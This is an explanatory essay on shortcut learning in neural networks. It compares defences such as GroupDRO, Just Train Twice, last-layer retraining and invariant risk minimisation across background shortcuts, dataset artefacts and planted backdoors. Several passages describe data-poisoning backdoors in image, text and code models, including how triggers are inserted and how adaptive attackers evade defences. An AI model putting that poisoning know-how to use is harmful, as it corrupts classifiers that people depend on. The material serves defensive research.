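# Testing defences against shortcut learning on many kinds of spurious correlation

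## What is shortcut learning, and how is a defence against it scored?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, and then fails when the cue no longer accompanies it. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and gathered cases from across the field. In one case, a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

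Other names for the problem include simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Researchers who use one name tend to cite only others who use it, as Delzer and Bender (2026) complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

The core feature is the information that should decide the answer, such as the animal's shape in a photograph labelled "cow". A spurious correlation is a statistical link between the label (the answer attached to each example) and a cue outside the intended task. If cow photographs usually show grass, the link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation whether or not any model uses it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a link, so it works on the training distribution but fails when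 the cue stops tracking the label. A defence is any method that aims to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut.

Ordinary testing rarely exposes shortcut learning, because researchers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, and both then contain the same correlations. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify by position. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels would have passed the original test just as well, so the test score could not show which rule the network had learned.

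### The Waterbirds example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that has become a standard one for studying shortcuts. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other, which makes the background a spurious cue.

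A group is the set of examples that share a class and a shortcut value, and a group label records which group an example belongs to. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The training counts in the table are real and come from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). The third column follows from a rule that uses only the background, and the fourth gives invented figures for a network that uses both cues.

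| Group | Training images | Accuracy of background-only rule | Accuracy of an illustrative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 96% |
| Average, weighted by training counts | 4,795 | 95.0% | 97.2% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 60% |

The background-only rule gets 4,555 of 4,795 images right without using anything about the bird. Real networks do better than that, but the pattern is similar. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a common image network, to an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. Roder and Schweighofer repeated the experiment with their own settings and got 93.6% on average and 74.9% in the worst group. The 240 mismatched images in the training set had helped a good deal to make the network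 use the bird. When Roder and Schweighofer removed them, average accuracy fell to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy to 33.4%.

Large general-purpose models also show a gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In the same comparison, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 86.5% on average and 70.6% in its worst group. It was not trained on Waterbirds, and its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. Some of the gap may come from birds that are hard to classify against any background.

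### Why ordinary training picks up the cue

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the undefended baseline in most experiments. It chooses the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is. The formula contains no term that specifies which feature the model should use. It also gives every image equal weight, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images.

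The loss cannot reach zero while any training image is misclassified, but a large network can fit a few exceptions individually instead of learning to rely on the bird. The ResNet50 that scored 60.0% in its worst test group had classified every training image correctly.

Ease of learning also affects which features a network relies on. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle into one image. One class always had a zero and a car, the other a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone. Shuffling the vehicles between images did not change their accuracy, even though a network trained only on the vehicles got 95.4% right. In a synthetic version of the test, networks relied on a simple feature that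 was right 95% of the time and ignored harder features that were always right, which lowered their accuracy on ordinary test data by about five points.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later qualified the digit result. It treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and finds that networks do generally pick up on the vehicles. A model whose answers ignore a feature may therefore still contain information about it, and some defences depend on that information.

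In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that the word "simple" conflates. They call how reliably a feature indicates the label its predictivity, and how easily a network can extract it its availability. In their experiments, deep networks could rely on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one if it was available enough, while linear models showed little such bias. They also tested birds and backgrounds from Waterbirds, holding the bird's predictivity at 99% and raising the background's. The network came to rely on the background far more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and dropping the background's colour each improved accuracy on images where the bird and background did not match.

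LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that shortcut learning occurs in a small case. They study a two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two inputs agree or differ. A third input matches the label in all but a small share of examples. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that lowers the loss, learns the third input exponentially fast. The network soon classifies most examples by a wide margin, which slows further learning, and the correct rule stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and to 0% where it doesn't. The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero. For a fixed share, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the correct rule too, without forgetting the third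 input.

It is less clear whether more data would fix the problem. Geirhos and colleagues thought that shortcuts rarely disappear as datasets grow. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a model minimises the length of its rule plus the length of the information needed to correct the rule's predictions. A rule about the background is short, but its exceptions accumulate as the dataset grows, until a longer rule about the birds gives a smaller total. In this theory, extra data helps only if it contains exceptions, because a cue that never fails in training needs no corrections. The theory also predicts that less data is sometimes safer, because it keeps the model from learning complex cues that are themselves unreliable.

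### Natural shortcuts, dataset artefacts and backdoors

The background in Waterbirds is an example of a natural shortcut, which relies on a correlation that exists in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfectly collected set of photographs would contain the correlation. It is spurious only because of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be the spurious one.

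A dataset artefact arises from the way people collected or annotated the data. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In crowdsourced training sets, the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the hypothesis are strongly correlated with contradiction. A model that relies on these words would wrongly decide that "The hall was empty" contradicts "Nobody was in the hall". In MultiNLI, a large dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs, Sagawa and colleagues found that only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples combined entailment with a negation word. Their ERM-trained language model, BERT, scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst of six groups.

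A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a network through training. Suppose an attacker pastes a small yellow square, called the trigger, into some landbird photographs and labels them "waterbird". A network trained on them may learn that the square means waterbird, and anyone can then force that answer by adding the square to an image. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classes this kind of data poisoning as a spurious correlation introduced on purpose. Shah and colleagues note that backdoor attacks exploit the same tendency of networks to learn superficial patterns.

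Definitions differ on whether a perfect correlation can be spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), describes a spurious cue as one that occurs with more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also counts cues that occur with only one class. The broader definition suits a comparison that includes backdoors, because an attacker can ensure that the trigger appears with only one label.

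### What the scores measure and what they miss

For natural shortcuts and dataset artefacts, researchers begin with Acc_g, the share of test examples in group g that the model classifies correctly. The main scores follow from it:

- Average accuracy = Σ_g w_g × Acc_g, where w_g is the weight of group g
- Worst-group accuracy = the smallest Acc_g
- Accuracy gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

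The choice of weights can change the average substantially. In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues spread each class evenly over the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. When they reported the average, they weighted each group by its share of the training set. The background-only rule scores 95% with those weights and 50% if every test image counts equally. Roder and Schweighofer dropped the weighting because some of their experiments have different groups in training and testing, so their 93.6% is a different quantity from the 97.3% above. Jiang and colleagues describe two other options, a plain mean over all groups and a mean over only the groups that contradict the training correlation.

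Backdoor research uses another pair of scores. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Researchers normally exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class from this second score.

Any of these numbers can look good while the model still relies on a shortcut. Average accuracy looks good whenever the test data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, which Delzer and Bender say is often the case. The accuracy gap can shrink because the model gets worse overall. A defence that lowered average accuracy from 97% to 62% and worst-group accuracy from 60% to 58% would cut the gap from 37 points to 4.

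Clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor, because its test images never contain the trigger. A model might classify 950 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 95%, and still label 490 of 500 landbirds "waterbird" once the yellow square is on them, for an attack success rate of 98%. The two scores belong together, because a model that labels every image "landbird" has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Even good results on both scores cover only the trigger in the test. A defence could bring the attack success rate down to 2% for a yellow square in the corner while the same square in the middle of the image still triggered the backdoor.

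Worst-group accuracy is the hardest of these scores to do well on, but it depends on how the researchers defined the groups. Suppose a photographer's signature appeared on 90% of the waterbird images on each background in Waterbirds, in both the training and test sets, and on no landbird images. If a defence removed all reliance on the background and the network came to rely on the signature instead, it would classify every landbird correctly and 90% of the waterbirds on either background. With groups defined by background, its weighted average accuracy would be 97.7%, its worst-group accuracy 90%, and the gap between them 7.7 points.

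The undefended network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and a gap of 37.3 points. The new worst-group score comes close to the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with their defence, which trains on the loss of the worst group. Yet the network is still not classifying birds. If the researchers had grouped the images by whether they had a signature, the waterbirds without one would have scored 0%.

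Most defences have results on only one kind of shortcut, but people who use them will encounter others. What can they infer from a good score on one shortcut about a defence's effect on another that was not used to design, train or tune the defence?

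## Why test a defence on natural shortcuts, dataset artefacts and backdoors alike?

Backgrounds, annotation habits and planted triggers have different origins and are mostly studied by different researchers. But they pose the same statistical problem, because in each case a cue predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formalises this idea by separating the true distribution of the world from the distorted distribution from which people collect data. Natural shortcuts rely on correlations in the true distribution, while artefacts and backdoors exist only in the distorted one. In a backdoor, the attacker adds a new feature f_adv (the trigger) to the inputs and makes it correlate with the target.

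Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, express the same point with probabilities. In poisoned training data, the attacker's chosen label has probability 1 given the trigger, but in the real world the trigger has no bearing on the label. The relationship between a background cue and the label also changes between environments, though usually less sharply. Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers could adapt defences from either field to the other, but they found only a few studies of the connection.

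A shared definition does not guarantee that a defence will transfer from one type to another. Two results about what cannot be learned from training data give a stronger reason to test on several types.

### Telling a planted feature from a natural one

Many backdoor defences treat poisoned examples as outliers that a defender can detect and remove. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this cannot work in general. Classical methods for removing outliers depend on knowing how the clean data is distributed, for example that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs, so a defender can only look for patterns that seem unusual or closely tied to a label. Natural datasets contain many such patterns.

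They demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. However, someone who had innocently collected many photographs of cats in hats could have produced much the same dataset. An algorithm that receives only the images and labels has no basis for flagging the hats in one case and accepting them in the other.

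The second demonstration used unaltered training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object can make a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet label the picture "tennis ball". Earlier research had found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. A natural feature can therefore behave like a trigger even when no attacker has planted it.

These demonstrations do not formally prove impossibility, and a crude trigger such as a coloured square may still be easy to find. But finding it requires an assumption about what triggers look like. Khaddaj and colleagues find such an assumption in each family of backdoor defence they examine. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones. An attacker can design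 around all three assumptions. A fourth family assumes that common features are enough for good accuracy, which seems unrealistic because many useful features are rare.

Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature φ, let g_φ(k) be the average margin by which models favour the given label on examples with that feature, when exactly k of their training examples contain it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such example:

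s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of examples. The attack's success justifies this. A model trained on all the poisoned examples responds to the trigger, while a model that has never seen it does not, so at some point between none and all of them, adding poisoned examples must raise the margin steeply.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the defence on eight attacks, which poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of CIFAR-10. To estimate feature strength, they trained 100,000 networks for each attack on random subsets of the data. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%. After they removed the most suspicious examples and retrained, it ranged from 83.1% to 85.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

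In one of the eight attacks, the assumption did not hold at first. Each random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets fixed this. The justification guarantees a steep rise somewhere, but not necessarily where the defence measures it.

The definition of strength also suggests that this defence might fail on other shortcuts. Khaddaj and colleagues give "sky" and "grass" as examples of weak features, since one more picture with grass hardly changes a model that has already seen many. But grass is the classic shortcut for recognising cows. Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, which a dog classifier should use. The assumption that makes the defence effective against triggers could make it overlook a common background, or remove useful pictures from a clean dataset.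 They tested the defence only on backdoors, so their results don't show whether either would happen.

### Telling a stable feature from an unstable one

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, reach a related conclusion about natural shortcuts. They consider data merged from several environments, such as different hospitals or time periods, with no record of which environment each example came from. They aim to find the feature whose relationship with the label stays the same in every environment.

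Their counterexample has a label and two features, shape and colour, each with two possible values. Suppose shape determines the label with 75% reliability in both environments. Colour follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. With equal amounts of data from both, colour matches the label 85% of the time overall.

Now suppose that colour determines the label with 85% reliability everywhere, while shape follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Shape then matches 75% of the time overall. In both cases, the merged data have the same proportions:

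- Both features match the label in 63.75% of examples.
- Only colour matches in 21.25%.
- Only shape matches in 11.25%.
- Neither matches in 3.75%.

No algorithm can determine from these proportions which account is true. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the spurious features correlate with the label, another causal model with a different set of stable features can produce the same merged data.

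They then built both versions with coloured images of handwritten digits. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. They compared ERM with two defences that do not need environment labels. Learning from Failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses an ordinary model's behaviour to guess the environments, then looks for a feature that works equally well in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the same kind of feature, but it was given the true environments.

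| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM trained on the stable feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

A researcher who tested EIIL only on the version with stable shape would think it an excellent defence, but with stable colour it does far worse than no defence. EIIL assumes that the ordinary model has relied mainly on the spurious feature, which is true when colour is spurious because colour is the better predictor in training. When colour is the stable feature, the assumption is wrong and EIIL steers the model away from the right answer.

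People usually know which feature their task concerns, but the merged data doesn't contain that knowledge. Someone has to supply it through extra information or build it into the defence as an assumption. Testing on one type of shortcut checks whether the assumption fits that type. It gives little reason to expect the assumption to fit other types, unless separate evidence shows that they share the property the defence depends on.

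### Defences and triggers that cross the boundary

Some methods do carry over. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, took a statistic that other researchers had used to find dataset artefacts and applied it to text backdoors. For a feature a, such as a word, and a label y, they calculate

z = (p̂(y|a) − p(y)) / √(p(y) × (1 − p(y)) / n)

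Here n is the number of training examples that contain the feature, p̂(y|a) is the share of those examples with label y, and p(y) is the share of all examples with that label. A large z means the feature and the label occur together far more often than chance would explain.

The statistic applies to both problems, as two invented examples show. Suppose the nonsense word "mb" appears in 100 film reviews, 98 of them labelled negative, in a dataset where half of all reviews are negative. Its score is 9.6. Suppose also that "nobody" appears in 100 hypotheses, 80 of them labelled as contradictions, in a dataset where a third of all hypotheses have that label. Its score is 9.9. Both scores are high enough to make the words suspicious, but they can't be used to determine which word an attacker planted.

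He et al. computed scores for words and for patterns of sentence structure, then discarded training examples with extreme scores. They tested this filter on datasets of film reviews (SST-2), offensive language (OLID), news topics (AG News) and question answering (QNLI). Each attack poisoned 20% of the training data. The trigger was a set of rare words, an inserted sentence or an unusual sentence structure. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95.9% of the time.

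The table gives the attack success rate after filtering, followed by the rate for a model trained without poisoned data. The second rate is a rough lower limit, and it is above zero because even a clean model misclassifies some inputs.

| Dataset | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.0% / 9.0% | 3.4% / 2.9% | 29.7% / 16.9% |
| OLID | 32.8% / 32.6% | 37.1% / 38.5% | 59.3% / 59.0% |
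| AG News | 0.7% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 0.7% | 99.5% / 4.1% |
| QNLI | 5.6% / 5.4% | 5.2% / 4.2% | 19.1% / 3.9% |

The filter works about as well as any defence could against inserted words and sentences. When the trigger is a sentence structure, the results range from almost perfect on OLID to complete failure on AG News, where the filter caught more than 90% of the poisoned examples but the rest were enough to plant the backdoor. The idea behind the statistic transfers well from artefacts to backdoors, but its success depends on whether the defender counts the right features. He et al. acknowledge that they did not test newer triggers such as writing style.

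Other evidence shows defences failing when a trigger looks natural. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched photograph collections for everyday objects, such as jeans, chairs and wheels, that often appear beside other objects. They took pictures in which one of these objects appeared with something else and changed the labels to a target class. Models trained on Open Images pictures classified 72% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's answer on 68% of images with the trigger. Comparable models without a backdoor classified 79% of clean images correctly.

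Four standard defences did not stop these attacks. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, identified the attacker's label in only 16% of models. Activation Clustering and STRIP found 9.7% and 4.0% of the poisoned images. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in the network's internal representations, found 65.0%, but removing the images it flagged and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

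In these datasets the objects were natural, but Wenger and colleagues had still planted the correlation by changing labels. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, studied models of computer code that had no planted correlation. They searched for short sequences of text that pushed a model towards a particular answer, and found that these "natural backdoors" were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target. They traced some to biases in the training data, such as variable names that happened to accompany one label. Natural backdoors were weaker than planted ones, but the affected inputs were harder to separate from clean ones in the model's internal representations. Training the model to unlearn a detected trigger worked well. The other defences they tried, most of them designed for planted backdoors, did not work consistently.

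### How the three types differ

The common statistical form leaves real differences, which can affect whether a defence works. The table describes typical cases.

| | Natural shortcut | Dataset artefact | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training data with the cue | Often large, as with the matching backgrounds on 95% of Waterbirds images | Varies with how people collected and annotated the data | Usually small, from 1% to 20% in the experiments above |
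| Strength of correlation | Usually imperfect, with some exceptions in training | Usually imperfect | Usually perfect among examples with the trigger |
| Adversary who adapts | No | No | Yes |
| Defender's knowledge | Often knows the cue and may have group labels | May find the cue by analysing the data | Usually does not know the trigger, the target label or whether an attack took place |

Whether a defence works against a given trigger can depend on how much of the training data is poisoned. He et al. also tested DAN, a defence that compares a model's internal representations with those of clean examples. Against the sentence-structure trigger on QNLI, DAN cut the attack success rate to 20.6% when 20% of the training data was poisoned, but the attack still succeeded 97.5% of the time when 10% was poisoned. A defence that works on backgrounds but not on backdoors may therefore be failing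 because the cue is rare, rather than because someone planted it.

Natural shortcuts can be rare too. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few training images from one class and left the labels unchanged. With one pattern of random noise, three images among 50,000 or more were enough to make networks noticeably more likely to choose that class when the pattern appeared. They were studying accidental correlations, but their procedure is essentially a backdoor attack that keeps the original labels.

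They also tested natural settings. In each trial they removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, then put back a few examples from a single class, such as aeroplanes. In five of nine trials, putting back ten images, less than 0.02% of the training set, made the network classify significantly more of the other objects in that setting as the chosen class.

Yang and colleagues point out that balancing the groups, a common defence against background shortcuts, does not suit correlations this rare. Penalising large weights and adding noise to the images each reduced the effect but did not remove it. Limiting the size of training updates did not help unless it also lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that each technique may suit only certain kinds of spurious correlation.

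The clearest difference is that backdoors involve an adversary. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that adds a "shortcut branch" to the network, on the assumption that this branch will learn poisoned examples early in training. Its evaluation includes an attacker who designs a trigger to prevent that. The attacker held the attack success rate in the branch to 55.6%, against 99.8% in the original one. When the defence ran, however, the shortcut branch still absorbed the poisoned examples at first. Backgrounds and annotation habits do not adapt to a defence, so tests on them alone cannot show how well it works against someone trying to break its assumption.

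### If the shortcut is known in advance

A specialised defence is enough for someone who already knows the shortcut and only needs to deal with that one. A hospital that finds a metal token on its X-rays can crop it out, whether or not cropping also stops backdoors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that many defences require prior knowledge of the shortcut. Such knowledge can be valuable. In the digit experiment, IRM did well on both versions once it had the environment labels.

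Even with this knowledge, it isn't clear which defence to use. Lin and colleagues also trained models to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the spurious cue. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with ERM and 75.0% with IRM, which used the gender annotations. Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, had the same annotations but reached only 58.1%. Similarly, the text filter included a feature designed for triggers based on sentence structure, but still failed against one such trigger on AG News.

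A defender may also know about one shortcut but not the others. Medical models have relied on image quality as well as on marks that identify the hospital, so cropping out the token could leave another cue in place. In the invented Waterbirds example, the model switched from the background to the photographer's signature. The defender is even less likely to know the cue in a backdoor attack, because the attacker chooses it, possibly after studying the defence.

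How widely to test a defence depends on what its developers claim for it. They need to show that a defence for one known cue works on that cue under realistic conditions, but if they offer it for shortcuts in general, they also need to test it on cues that do not fit the assumption behind it.

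## What does each kind of defence assume about the shortcut?

Most defences against natural shortcuts and dataset artefacts change how much each training example counts, or which features the model uses for its answer. Backdoor defences mostly look for something to remove, such as poisoned examples or the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. If we know what a defence assumes about the shortcut, we can predict which shortcuts will defeat it.

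### Reweighting and GroupDRO

The simplest correction is to give rare groups more weight. If a group makes up a share p_g of the training data, reweighting multiplies the loss on each of its examples by 1/p_g, so that every group has the same total weight. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) is the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

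minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that grows with the loss, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the network with a step proportional to that group's weight. A group with high loss therefore gains weight until its loss falls.

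Reweighting sets weights by group size alone, which works poorly when some small groups are easier to fit than others. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8% accuracy in the worst group, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while GroupDRO reached 77.7%. But GroupDRO can fail when a large network memorises every training example, because no group then has a high loss left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the spurious cue, GroupDRO and ERM both scored 41.1% in the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation and raised GroupDRO's score to 86.7%.

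Both methods need group labels, so someone must already have identified the cue. Delzer and Bender point out that such labels are rarely available in practice. Both methods also need training examples that are exceptions to the spurious correlation. If every image with a yellow square has the label "waterbird", the group of landbirds with a square is empty and has no loss to minimise.

### Learning from a first model's errors

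Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method that does without group labels in the training set. Just Train Twice (JTT) has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes over the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong into an error set E.
3. Train a new model on all the data, counting each example in E λ times.

The second model minimises

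λ × Σ_{i in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

JTT assumes that the first model learns the shortcut before it learns to handle the exceptions, so that its errors reveal them. Theoretical work surveyed by Jiang and colleagues supports this for many cues, because networks often pick up spurious features early in training. On Waterbirds, the first model's errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7% with JTT. On MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 2.2% of the errors, the gain was smaller, from 67.9% to 72.6%.

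On Waterbirds, JTT worked best when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data. With fewer or more passes, the model's errors were less informative. Liu and colleagues chose the number of passes using a validation set with group labels, so the method still needs some knowledge of the cue.

Learning from Failure, which appeared in the digit experiment above, uses the same idea but trains its two models together. The first, biased model uses a loss function that favours examples it already classifies well. The second model is trained with each example weighted by ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D), where ℓ_B is the biased model's loss on that example and ℓ_D is the second model's. An example therefore counts for more when the biased model's loss on it is high relative to the second model's.

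JTT could strengthen a backdoor by giving extra weight to errors. Suppose the first model has not yet learned the trigger and correctly recognises a landbird with a yellow square. The poisoned label is "waterbird", so the image counts as an error and JTT gives it extra weight. If the model has already learned the trigger, it makes no errors on the poisoned images, so JTT has nothing to correct.

### A worked example with two shortcuts

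A model's errors can also reveal one shortcut and hide another. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bird photographs, half show waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of each class. A photographer's signature appears on 90% of the waterbird images and 10% of the landbird images, so it predicts the label with 90% accuracy. The two cues are independent within each class. The first model uses only the background, and JTT counts each of its errors 19 times.

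| Cues that match the label | Images | First model | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and signature | 855 | Right | 1 | 855 |
| Background only | 95 | Right | 1 | 95 |
| Signature only | 45 | Wrong | 19 | 855 |
| Neither | 5 | Wrong | 19 | 95 |

In the weighted data, the background matches the label in 950 of 1,900 units of weight, or 50%, so it no longer helps predict the label. The signature still matches in 1,710 units, or 90%. It doesn't match the label in 100 images, but the first model got 95 of those right because of their backgrounds, so only five entered the error set.

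If the signature is easier to learn than the bird, the second model may rely on the signature instead. If groups are defined by background, worst-group accuracy could then rise from 0% to 90% without revealing the new shortcut, as in the earlier signature example. GroupDRO would also miss the signature if its group labels recorded only the background.

Running the procedure again does not necessarily solve the problem. If the defender discards the first set of weights and counts each of the second model's 100 errors nine times, the signature becomes useless but the background is 95% accurate again. Multiplying the two sets of weights would balance all four rows at 855, but each of the five images in the last row would count 171 times, and a large network could memorise them.

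Liu and colleagues tried updating the error set during the second stage on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they updated it every 10 passes and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. Their test involved only one known shortcut, but it suggests that frequent updates can do harm.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, developed deep feature reweighting (DFR), one of the defences that rely on information a network holds but does not use in its answers. They first train a network with ERM. They then discard its last layer, which converts the network's internal features into a score for each class, and fit a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size:

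minimise over W: Σᵢ ℓ(W × φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × ‖W‖₁

Here φ(xᵢ) is the set of features from the fixed, trained network, and W is the new layer. The last term penalises the total size of the weights, so the layer tends to drop irrelevant features.

Their evidence that the features are already in the network is strong for Waterbirds. A network that never saw a mismatched background in training scored 38.4% in the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. For a network trained on the standard dataset, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. These networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, but on joined images like those Shah and colleagues used, Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without this pretraining.

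The joined images also showed where the assumption can fail. Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the core feature accurately if the simple cue had some exceptions in training, or if the core feature was not much more complex than the cue. They recovered it less reliably when the cue was a handwritten digit that matched the label perfectly and the core feature was a photograph of a vehicle. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

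A new last layer cannot always make up for how the rest of the network was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet model rely more on shape and less on texture. On images where the two conflicted, retraining only the last layer on pictures without their normal textures raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures produced a share of 81.4%.

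The result also depends on the retraining data. For example, the new layer could still rely on signatures if they predict the label in a set with equal numbers of each bird on each background.

### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that used the true environments in the digit experiment, looks for features whose relationship with the label stays the same across environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's. The difference between the countries shows that grass is an unreliable feature for identifying cows.

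Formally, IRM seeks a representation Φ for which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) for every e

R_e is the average loss in environment e. The digit experiment shows why this can work. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single confidence level is right in both for a classifier based on colour. Shape matched the label 75% of the time in each, so a classifier based on shape can use the same confidence in both.

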